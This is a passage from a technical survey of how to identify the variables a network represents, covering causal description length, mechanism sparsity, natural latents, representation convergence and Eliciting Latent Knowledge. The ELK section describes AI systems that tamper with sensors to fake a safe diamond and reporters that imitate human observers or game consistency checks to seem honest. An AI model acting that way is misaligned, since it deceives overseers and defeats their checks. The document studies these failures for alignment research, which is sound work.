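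The algorithmic Markov condition concerns descriptions of things. Once we have the shortest description of a thing's direct causes, learning about anything else that it does not affect should not help us describe it more briefly. Janzing and Schölkopf also apply this idea to the mechanisms in a causal graph, which they assume arose independently. Then no mechanism's description helps to shorten another's, and in the true graph

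K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = Σ K(P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ)),

up to a constant. K is Kolmogorov complexity, and PAⱼ stands for the direct causes of Xⱼ. Describing every mechanism separately is therefore already the shortest way to describe the whole. A wrong graph tends to repeat information.

In their main example, X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y follows a bell curve with its centre at μ + λ or μ − λ, depending on X, and a spread of σ. If X causes Y, we need to describe a fair coin and a rule with three numbers, μ, λ and σ. If Y causes X, we need the same three numbers to describe the two humps in the distribution of Y. The probability that X = 1 is then

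½[1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)],

so we have to give μ again, along with λ/σ². If each number takes 10 bits, the first graph takes 30 bits and the second takes 50. The second graph also leaves a coincidence unexplained, since the data form two bell curves only if the position and slope of this function exactly match the humps. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that, with two variables, the longer of the two descriptions is never more than about twice as long as the shorter.

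For circuits as small as M and M*, the unspecified constant is larger than any difference between them. But suppose comparing the shapes takes a complicated rule f, comparing the faces takes an unrelated rule g, and each rule takes 1,000 bits to describe. M uses each rule once and takes about 2,000 bits. M* uses f for D1 and again inside D2, so it takes about 3,000 bits, and we should reject it.

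However, a third graph keeps the variables of M* and adds an arrow from D1 to D2, so that D2 = XNOR(D1, g). It also takes about 2,000 bits. We can therefore use the condition to decide which arrows to draw between D1 and D2, but not whether to use D2 or B2 as a variable. Janzing and Schölkopf take the variables as given.

They also assume that the graph has no cycles and that no unobserved variable affects two of the observed ones. For a trained network, the most doubtful assumption is that the mechanisms arose independently. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the same errors, so mechanisms in different layers may share information even in the true graph. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) uses minimum description length instead, which again makes the result depend on the choice of code.

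### Recovering variables from sparse changes

Other researchers have used sparse graphs to find the variables themselves. They ask when the variables are *identifiable*, meaning that the evidence and assumptions leave only one set of variables, apart from harmless differences such as their order or units. If the observations mix the variables in an arbitrary non-linear way, the variables are never identifiable without further assumptions.

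*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2024) proves that a preference for sparse causal graphs can decide between sets of variables that reconstruct the data equally well. One example uses a video of a scene that includes a robot and a ball, and a record of the actions taken. Suppose an action moves only the robot. If the variables are the positions of the robot and the ball, the action needs one arrow. The sum and difference of the two positions would reconstruct the video equally well, but the action changes both, so it would need two arrows. A penalty on arrows therefore selects the separate positions.

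The proof relies on several assumptions:

- A smooth, reversible function turns the hidden variables into the observations, apart from random noise.
- Once we know the past and the actions, the hidden variables are independent of one another, so none affects another at the same moment.
- Each hidden variable depends on only a few actions or past variables.
- The actions or past variables influence the hidden variables in sufficiently varied ways.

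Under these assumptions, we can recover every variable separately for some graphs. For others, the theory predicts which variables will remain mixed. Lachapelle and colleagues confirmed these predictions on synthetic data.

An earlier version of this work, *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), connects the result to the hypothesis that changes in the world usually affect only a few mechanisms at a time. This is useful because we do not need to know which variables a change affected, as long as it affected few of them.

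The theorems concern continuous variables, but we can apply the same reasoning to the sealed device. Suppose an experimenter changes the shapes, the faces or both, so that a matching pair stops matching or a mismatched pair starts to match.

| Change | Affected variables in M | Affected variables in M* |
|---|---|---|
| The shapes alone | B1 | D1, D2 |
| The faces alone | B2 | D2 |
| Both pairs together | B1, B2 | D1 |

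Which ontology has the sparser graph depends on which changes occur. If the shapes and the faces never change together, M needs two arrows from changes to variables, and M* needs three. If the faces sometimes change alone but the shapes change only together with the faces, M needs three and M* needs two.

### What the assumptions allow for language models

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* applies results of this kind to language models. A sparse decomposition is unique only if the data also vary in the right ways. For example, one method trains an autoencoder on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. It can recover sentiment and topic as separate variables unless the two always change together.

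Researchers can often create the necessary variation by writing pairs of texts that differ in sentiment but not in topic. They still have to choose which differences to create, and for the sealed device this choice could favour either M or M*. The paper accepts that what we can identify depends on the tests available to us, and compares the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised, that seem identical until someone brings a magnet. On this view, a structure is identifiable if the available tests can recover it, and we need not suppose that a single true set of variables lies behind it.

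How precisely we need to identify the variables depends on the purpose. To sort inputs into two classes, we only need to recover the variables up to a linear mixture. To steer a model's behaviour, we may only need to separate one group of related variables from the others. To edit a single piece of knowledge, we need to isolate each variable. Attributing B2 rather than D2 to the device also requires isolating each variable, because the two sets of variables carry the same information and differ only in how they divide it.

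## Natural latents: an ontology fixed by the environment

The criteria discussed so far compare descriptions of a network. Another approach starts from the network's environment. If every good predictor must carry the information in certain variables, we might expect to find those variables in any well-trained network, and we wouldn't need to rank descriptions by length.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

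This idea comes from a series of blog posts that John Wentworth brought together in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). One of Wentworth's examples is a gear. It contains a huge number of atoms, but we only need its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Another example is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Chaos soon wipes out any usable information about where each ball started, leaving only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box, which are the variables of the ideal gas law.

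The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from such cases. Wentworth divides it into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself holds all the information that matters far away.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds and learning systems use approximately the same summaries.

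Wentworth considered the first two claims empirical and the third partly mathematical, and said that nobody yet had the tools to test them. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) separates the hypothesis from any particular mathematical description of natural abstractions. This matters because theorems about one kind of variable can be correct even if minds converge on another kind, or on none.

### Mediation and redundancy

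Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Their observations have two parts, X1 and X2, and both agents assign the same probability to every combination of values, so their predictions reveal no difference between them, as in Quine's problem of translation. But each model explains the observations with *latents* (unobserved variables), and Alice's may be nothing like Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

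Their answer uses two conditions on a latent Λ:

- **Mediation.** X1 and X2 are independent once we know Λ. For example, a run of sixes from a die of unknown bias makes further sixes more likely, but not for someone who already knows the bias.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. For example, we can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of its picture.

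A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. We can measure it in any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the molecules in one chunk don't help us predict those in a distant one.

The variable B2 from circuit M can also be a natural latent. Suppose two people either always wear the same expression or always wear different ones, with equal probability, while the expressions change at random from day to day. We photograph them on Monday and Tuesday. Either photograph shows whether the two faces match, which is B2. Once we know B2, Monday's photograph doesn't help us predict Tuesday's. D2 is not a natural latent here, because it also depends on the shapes, which are not in the photographs.

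### Any mediator determines any redundant latent

The central theorem concerns two latents over the same observations. If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. With exact conditions, the proof takes five steps:

1. Fix any value of Λ. By mediation, X1 and X2 are now independent.
2. f1(X1) and f2(X2) are then independent too, because each depends on only one of the parts.
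3. By redundancy, both of them equal Λ′.
4. Let p be the probability that Λ′ has some particular value. The probability that f1(X1) and f2(X2) both have this value is p × p, because they are independent, and also p, because they are always equal. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1.
5. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value once Λ is fixed, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* describes a mediator as containing essentially all the information that the two parts share, and a redundant latent as containing essentially no other information.

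Real systems satisfy the conditions only approximately. The mediation error is the number of bits of information that X1 and X2 still share once we know Λ. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ′, also in bits, that remains after we see only one of the parts. If these errors are at most ε_med and ε_red, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once we know Λ.

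### When translation is guaranteed

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Because it is redundant, the theorem implies that every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator, containing only information that every other mediator also contains. Because it also mediates, it determines every redundant latent and is the largest of those. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same two parts, each latent determines the other, so the two latents differ only in how they label their values.

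Alice therefore gets her guarantee if her latent is natural and Bob's mediates. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates between X1 and X2, or he could use X2. For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. The proof assumes that Alice's latent mediates. Without this assumption, she could also get the guarantee by using a constant, since a constant is a function of any latent, even though it explains nothing.

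The result concerns what Alice can guarantee before she knows which latent Bob uses. If she already knows, she may find that her latent is a function of his even though hers is not natural.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times (batch X1) and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips (batch X2). The bias mediates exactly between X1 and X2, since the flips are independent once we know it.

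The majority result of the first batch is almost redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch nearly always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Wentworth and Lorell check this with a rough estimate. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about ±0.03, so about 6% of coins are too close to fair to call. Each of those leaves about one bit of uncertainty, which averages to about 0.06 bits over all coins.

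By the theorem, the uncertainty about the majority given the bias is at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Because one of the two redundancy errors is zero, the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, so the bound is reasonably tight.

However, neither variable is an exact natural latent. The bias mediates between the two batches, but we can't determine it exactly from a finite number of flips. The majority is almost redundant, but it explains only a small part of the about 3.9 bits that the batches share. We can look for a compromise by sorting the share of heads in the first batch into ten equal ranges.

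| Latent, computed from the first batch | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Which side was more common | 2.9 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Share of heads, in ten equal ranges | 1.0 bits | 0.44 bits |

Finer ranges reduce the mediation error but increase the redundancy error, so even a textbook case like the bias of a coin is a natural latent only in a fairly loose sense.

### Smallest without a programming language

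Under minimum description length, M was simpler than M* when both were written in truth tables, but not when they were written in parity gates. The choice of language can't affect which latents are natural, because the "smallest" latent is defined by which variables determine which others. Writing B2 in a different language changes the length of its definition, but B2 can still be determined from either photograph.

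The disadvantage is that one variable can determine another in a very complicated way. Bob might use an encrypted copy of X1 as a latent. It would still mediate and determine Alice's natural latent, but Alice would have to break the cipher to translate it. The unrestricted alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues had the same weakness.

The theorem also identifies a natural latent only up to relabelling. Suppose the photographs also show a pair of shapes that either always match or always differ. The pair of variables (B1, B2) is then a natural latent over the two photographs, and so is (D1, D2), because each pair determines the other. The environment selects B2 over D2 if the photographs show only the faces, but it doesn't select M over M* if they show everything.

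*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* combines natural latents with description length. It starts from the observation that the usual theory treats the shortest program for some data as a black box. In its example, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks the bartender for "one of those". Each of them compresses what they have seen into a shared string, which encodes what drinks of that kind have in common, and a separate string for each drink's incidental details. If both people's shared strings satisfy versions of mediation and redundancy, a short program can compute either one from the other. Translation therefore doesn't require an enormous lookup table, although the short program might take impractically long to run. But both people have to measure length in the same programming language, so the result still depends on the choice of language.

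### Causal states

Physicists had already found a similar smallest predictive summary. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) studies processes that produce a sequence of symbols, and puts two pasts in the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal state predicts the future as well as the whole past does, and it is a function of any other summary of the past that predicts equally well. Statisticians call a summary with these properties a *minimal sufficient statistic*. Any equally predictive summary with the same entropy has the same states under different labels, except for pasts with zero probability. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the aim as predicting optimally while attributing as little structure to the system as possible.

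A causal state mediates between past and future, but it need not be redundant. In a sequence of 0s and 1s where a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is followed by either symbol with equal probability, the causal state is the last symbol. The future alone doesn't always determine it, because a 0 can follow either symbol. The causal state holds 0.92 bits, while the past and the future share only 0.25. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that these two quantities are equal exactly when the future also determines the causal state. In the sequence 0101…, for example, both are one bit, and the causal state is a natural latent.

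Causal states therefore exist for every process the theory covers, but they guarantee translation only between agents that summarise the past. An agent that used the future as its latent might lack the information in the causal states. Causal states also depend on the task. If two pasts give the same probabilities for the next ten symbols but different probabilities for later ones, they belong to different causal states, although someone who only needs to predict ten symbols could merge them.

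### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if each part alone determines some common value and the parts are independent given that value. Even strongly correlated variables can fail this requirement. Suppose we observe only B1 and B2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they agree 90% of the time. All four combinations occur, so only a constant can be recovered exactly from either one alone. A constant leaves the 0.53 bits of information they share unexplained. Using B1 as the latent would explain all of it, but B2 alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about B1.

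A weaker definition allows latents that contain some randomness of their own. Such a latent, called a *stochastic natural latent*, forms a triple with X1 and X2 in which each variable mediates between the other two. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, these triples are relatively easy to look for in data.

Lorell (*Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, 2026) used AI models to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists approximately, a deterministic one does too, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. An earlier proof seemed to give a factor of nine but was flawed. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the new one. Others have since reduced the factor to 96, and it can't be lower than about 1.95. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with an error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one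 with an error of at most 0.96 bits. That guarantee is too weak to be of much practical use.

### How the observations are divided

Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide their observations into parts. This choice matters a great deal for the photographs, which record four expressions, one for each person on each day. We could group these by person instead of by day.

| X1 | X2 | Natural latent |
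|---|---|---|
| Both people on Monday | Both people on Tuesday | Whether the two people's expressions match |
| The first person on both days | The second person on both days | Whether the expressions changed between the days |

If the two people always match or always differ, then either both changed expression between Monday and Tuesday or neither did. Each person's pair of expressions therefore shows whether both people changed expression, and once we know that, one person's expressions don't help us predict the other's. The data are the same in both rows, but the natural latents mean different things. We could sensibly divide the data by day or by person, so the environment fixes the ontology only after someone has chosen the parts.

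The agents must also agree on the probabilities. The bounds allow for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but small disagreements about predictions can have large effects. This limits what we can conclude about a human and a more capable AI system, because they would probably make somewhat different predictions.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even if Bob's latent determines Alice's, Bob may have no separate variable for what Alice's latent represents. A program that simulates every molecule of a gas contains enough information to calculate the temperature, but may never do so. The theorem therefore doesn't give us the direct translator, the function that would read off what a predictor itself represents.

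Wentworth and Lorell argue informally for two predictions about trained systems. A system that must pass its information through a narrow channel should tend to represent the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with losing any single input should tend to track redundant information. Both predictions are plausible, but neither follows from the theorems.

In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader distinguishes the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that only one natural set exists. Another gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track the position of a third "reference" island against the stars as they sail between two others. The navigators and Western anthropologists were describing voyages across the same ocean, but they had great difficulty understanding each other's spatial concepts.

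Wentworth replied that people's needs partly determine which natural abstractions they use, so a tribe on an island near the equator may have no use for "snow". On this view, natural abstractions are discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow cannot have very close but different ones. This would explain how people learn a word from a few examples. The view is consistent with the navigators' case, but a network could still use natural abstractions that no human uses.

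One of the commenters also points out that a complete summary may be too large for an agent to handle. What the agent should then leave out depends on its goals. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that Bob's latent explains everything the two parts share. In *The Plan – 2025 Update*, they call natural latents a "major foothold" on the problem and report that their main focus has moved to finding the next one.

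### Do trained models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of merging neural networks and a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues as evidence that concepts converge in practice. The paper proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. In one test, the researchers gave images to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each image-caption pair, they found the nearest neighbours in each model's activations and counted how many the two models had in common. The overlap grew as the models became more capable.

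*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of the reported similarity is an effect of model size. Measures that compare all the activations at once, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), give unrelated models a positive score that grows with the number of neurons. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, so their best-matching pair of layers tends to score higher by chance. Neighbour overlap is less affected by the number of neurons. When each input's ten nearest neighbours are picked from 1,000 other inputs, two unrelated models share 1% of those neighbours on average, however wide the models are.

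To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues randomly re-paired the inputs and measured how much similarity remained. After this correction, the trend in global measures largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, consider global convergence an open question. They found that the correction itself can remove a trend when researchers report only the best match among layers. In one family of language models, it changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its original direction when the layers were fixed.

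Shi and colleagues also examined a finding that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger sets of inputs. This happens partly because a larger set contains closer neighbours, which makes the test finer. The overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the size of the set. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) had reported convergence in minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest total length of links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared between vision and language models join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the neighbour test.

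Other studies question what causes the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Average CKA was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights, so training made the models less alike by this measure. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the early processing of the input. CKA is an unreliable guide to how much models have in common, but the result means that a high score is not evidence that training has found common variables.

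Shared training data may explain some of the rest. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found robust clusters of topically related concepts in three of four models, but robust clusters of true synonyms in only one. This suggests that the models learned which words occur together more than what the words mean. Models trained on human text and captions may also learn human concepts because people wrote the data, even if the environment alone would not have led to those concepts.

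*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. "Overwhelming" seems too strong for global similarity, given the disputes over how to measure it, but agreement about neighbours has survived several corrections.

This agreement in geometry is only indirect evidence for natural latents, because the theorems are about information. Suppose one network stores B1 and B2 as horizontal and vertical positions, and another stores D1 and D2 that way. Their latents are equivalent. But each of the four states has two nearest neighbours in each network, and only one of them is the same in both, fewer than the average of 1.33 expected by chance. A test that compares nearest neighbours would therefore find no convergence, even though the two networks carry the same information.

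Shared neighbours also don't show that a network uses what its activations encode. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation, and calls for studying how representations function in a system's tasks. Saha and colleagues found that a direction can encode a property of the input but hardly affect the network's answers. If two networks shared such a direction, a comparison of their activations would count the match as convergence.

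## Eliciting latent knowledge: which reporter is simplest

A network can contain the information we want without having a separate variable for it, so we still need a function, called a reporter, that turns its internal state into answers. If we train the reporter on examples, different reporters can fit them, and which one we get depends partly on the kind of simplicity we reward. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a training objective that would select a reporter whose answers match the information in the network, instead of what a person would conclude.

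### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A *predictor* receives the first part of a camera recording and a plan of action, and predicts the rest of the recording. The system searches for plans whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others might swap it for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the real one is stolen, the predictor has to take the fake or the picture into account, so the information that the diamond is gone should be somewhere in its internal state.

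The *reporter* is a second function that learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from that state. People label only the cases they fully understand and hope the reporter will also be right about the others.

Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The two graphs have different variables. For example, the predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

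The *direct translator* is a reporter that computes the human variable from the predictor's variables, in this case by checking each point for the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the plan and the recording, including the predicted part, to work out what a person who saw them would believe. Both give the right answer whenever people judge correctly, so both fit the labels perfectly. But if a plan makes the diamond look safe on camera when it isn't, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

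A single mistake in the labels would make the human simulator fit better, because it would reproduce the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside by assuming perfect labels.

Harder training examples rule out only some of the reporters that imitate a human observer. A trusted person could tamper with the camera in ways that fool other people, and then supply the true labels. These examples would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideal observer who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics unknown to humans. AI assistants could teach the labellers some of that physics, but perhaps not everything the predictor has learned.

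Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty on the reporter's structure. They reject a penalty if they can describe even one plausible predictor for which it would favour the human simulator. Such a counterexample shows that the penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

### Short reporters

A penalty on complexity might favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The human simulator has to include people's whole model of the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, while the direct translator only has to specify how each human concept is represented in the predictor. Training a separate reporter for each question should increase the direct translator's advantage, because each translator would need only a few concepts, while each human simulator would still need the whole model.

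The trouble is that the length of the human simulator depends only on the human model, while the direct translator can grow with the predictor. Suppose the human simulator takes 10 million bits to describe, and the direct translator takes 10 bits for each variable in the predictor. (These figures are invented.)

| Variables in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
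|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 million bits | 10 million bits | Direct translator |
| 1 million | 10 million bits | 10 million bits | Neither |
| 100 million | 1,000 million bits | 10 million bits | Human simulator |

Christiano and colleagues give a more precise case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change in steps under fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and infer objects from these counts, such as one that moves diagonally.

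The direct translator has to store the cell pattern of every object, so its length is proportional to the number of cells in the patterns. The human simulator has to store how the objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues argue that the length of this description grows more slowly. For example, "moves diagonally" is the same length whether the object has five cells or five million. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be shorter than the direct translator.

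Christiano and colleagues concede that the physical version of this story, with ever more layers between people and atoms, is not very realistic and could not continue forever. Which reporter is simplest depends on how long the translation is in real networks. Researchers who use only linear alignment maps assume that it is short. It would be short if human concepts were natural latents and predictors gave each one its own variable, though the theorems about natural latents don't guarantee this.

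### Fast reporters

A short program need not be fast. A program that tries every possible key to a cipher takes only a few lines but may run for centuries, while a table of stored answers is long but gives each answer almost immediately. Penalising computation time can therefore favour a different program than penalising length. A time penalty seems to favour the direct translator, which can reuse results the predictor has already computed, whereas the human simulator has to run inference in the human model to answer even one question.

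A large predictor also causes problems here, because even a very quick operation on each variable takes a lot of computation if there are 10 trillion variables. In the Game of Life, the direct translator has to compare every cell with a stored pattern, while the human simulator uses coarse counts.

However, reasoning from observations back to their causes can be extremely hard, and this might make the human simulator slow enough that a penalty on computation time would favor the direct translator. The training set would need many questions that take very long to answer from the human model but that the predictor has already answered. A question about an encrypted message wouldn't help if the predictor can't decrypt the message either. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to construct such a training set, but they can't rule it out, and they consider this penalty more promising than a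 penalty on complexity.

### Reading the predictor early

The predictor must compute what happens in the room before it can compute what the camera will show, so a reporter that depends on the finished recording is suspect. We could penalise the total computation needed to produce every activation a reporter reads and to run the reporter itself.

Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later tears on camera. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen tears, because the human's belief depends on that.

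Christiano and colleagues produce a counterexample by reversing the order. A careful robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is not yet settled. A reporter can save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. The penalty favours this shortcut if it ever saves time on the training cases.

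### Predictors that are short but huge

The direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might test whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would be meaningless in a predictor with different variables. The human simulator works with any predictor that produces recordings in the same format. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising reporters that work with many predictors.

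This penalty can be justified in terms of description length. If we know how people expect diamonds to behave, and which of the predictor's variables stand for diamonds, we know a good deal about how those variables behave. The direct translator therefore helps to describe the predictor. To take this into account, we should compare reporters by the total of their own length and the length of the predictor *given* that reporter. The table shows these totals for a long predictor and a short one, again with invented figures, in millions of bits.

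| Predictor by itself | Reporter | Length of reporter | Predictor, given the reporter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Direct translator | 30 | 75 | 105 |
| 100 | Human simulator | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | Direct translator | 30 | 0 at best | 30 |
| 5 | Human simulator | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The direct translator is 20 million bits longer than the human simulator. It saves 25 million bits with the long predictor, which more than makes up for its extra length, but at most 5 million with the short predictor.

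The human simulator can also directly avoid a penalty on the number of predictors it works with. It can include a description of the intended predictor, compare it with the actual one, and give nonsensical answers if they differ, so that it works with exactly one predictor. Checking one random detail before each answer is enough, so the check takes hardly any time, and it adds little length if the predictor has a short description.

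A predictor can have a short description and still be large. The rules of the Game of Life, for example, fit in three sentences but can govern a trillion cells. For a predictor like this, the direct translator is long and slow because there are so many cells, while the check is easy to include because the rules are short. Combining the penalties on complexity, time and the number of predictors therefore doesn't guarantee the right reporter.

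One reply is that a realistic predictor can't have a short description, even if the laws of physics do. Its description must also specify which initial arrangements of atoms are likely, and some of those arrangements are people, with their psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this helps, because the human simulator also contains a description of how people think, so it shortens the description of that part of the predictor just as well. They don't regard the question as settled.

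### Checking answers against one another

The human simulator's answers may each look reasonable but together form an odd pattern. Suppose some plans include a harmless-looking step, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, that corrupts the camera. The predictor calculates that these plans lead to tampering 49% of the time and, independently, actually protect the diamond 1% of the time. The diamond will therefore look safe in about half of the cases.

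People don't know about the memory fault, so they consider tampering and successful protection equally unlikely. When the diamond looks safe, either one would explain why, and they have no reason to suppose that both happened. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and successful protection in another 25%, but hardly ever both. If the two reports were independent, it would make both in about 6% of cases. A penalty on unexplained negative correlations like this one would favour the direct translator.

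A bad reporter could still pass such tests by simulating a person and then adjusting the answers to remove the suspicious correlations. The right adjustments depend on where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would reveal these errors but take a lot of computation. A model only twice as large as the human one might reveal enough of them, and then the extra computation would not grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight", and think some consistency test might make honesty much easier to compute than a convincing pretence.

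### Proposals from outside

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the problem, later held a contest for solutions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews the 197 entries, 32 of which won prizes for overcoming all the counterexamples published so far. It gives new counterexamples to the winning ideas, including these:

| Proposal | How a bad reporter could succeed |
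|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | Encode useful information in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon |
| Require similar internal states to produce similar answers | Exploit a predictor that stores sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Limit how many activations the reporter reads | Use cases where fewer activations settle what people will believe than what is true |
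| Edit the predictor's state to change one answer, then check the others | Treat a small edit as a coded instruction, and simulate a person who is imagining the change |
| Train reporters for a series of increasingly capable predictors, and penalise large changes between them | Simulate a person whenever the predictor starts to use a new way of modelling the world |

The fourth proposal resembles an interchange intervention, and its counterexample arises for the same reason as contrived alignment maps. If the reporter can be any function of the predictor's state, a test that observes only the reporter's answers can't show whether an edit changed how the predictor represents the world.

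Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. ARC states this assumption explicitly and sometimes adds other pessimistic ones. We therefore can't infer from the counterexamples what would happen with a network whose translation is short. In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and reject a plan if even one reporter detected tampering. This strategy needs only one good reporter, but it doesn't show how to get one.

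### Interpretations that make the answers true

Logic gives a reason to worry even about reporters that never misstate what they read from the predictor. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which matches its words to things. Kurt Gödel proved that, in standard formal logic, every set of sentences that doesn't contradict itself is true under some interpretation. In 1980 Putnam, the philosopher who discussed rocks and automata, used results of this kind to question what fixes the meanings of our own words.

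A reporter could use the same freedom by predicting which answers the labellers would give, then assigning words to parts of the predictor so that those answers come out "true". It might attach the word "diamond" to the predictor's variable for eggs. The reporter would then translate faithfully according to its own dictionary while giving the same answers as the human simulator.

The sealed device allows a small version of this. Suppose we train a reporter to answer whether the faces match, and the shapes happen to match in every labelled case. B1 is then always 1, so B2 and D2 always have the same value, and a reporter that reads D2 fits every label. It will make mistakes when the shapes differ. Labels for such cases would correct it, but they wouldn't show whether the device stores B2 or stores D1 and D2 and leaves the reporter to compute XNOR(D1, D2).

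More data should eliminate many accidental dictionaries, since two different parts of the world rarely behave exactly alike, and a penalty on length should eliminate others. Neither helps much if the reporter can construct a new dictionary for each question. Requiring one fixed dictionary would be better, but we would have to enforce this inside the reporter, whose workings are as hard to interpret as the predictor's.

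Another response is to train the reporter to imitate interpretability experts explaining parts of the predictor, instead of training it on facts about the vault. The experts could also trace how each part developed during training. This would at least make the predictor's structure relevant to the reporter's success. However, the reporter would copy the experts' mistakes, and the experts would still need a standard for choosing among rival ways of dividing the predictor into parts.

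*ELK Thought Dump* treats truth as a relation between two sets of beliefs. If Alice judges Bob's beliefs to be true, this means only that they correspond to her own, and she may be wrong. Likewise, the labels let us compare the reporter's answers with our beliefs, but we want the reporter most when our beliefs are wrong. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say in general what the correct translation is, or why we should expect one to exist. They rely on cases such as the missing diamond, where the right answer is obvious to anyone who knows what happened.

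### What a finite set of labels can fix

Another argument is meant to show that no method could safely extend a limited set of labels. Suppose a method starts from easy cases, never wrongly answers "yes", and always gets at least one new case right. We could add the new case to the labels and run the method again. If this always works, we can repeat it until the reporter answers every case correctly, including cases so strange that people would first have to decide what their words should mean in them.

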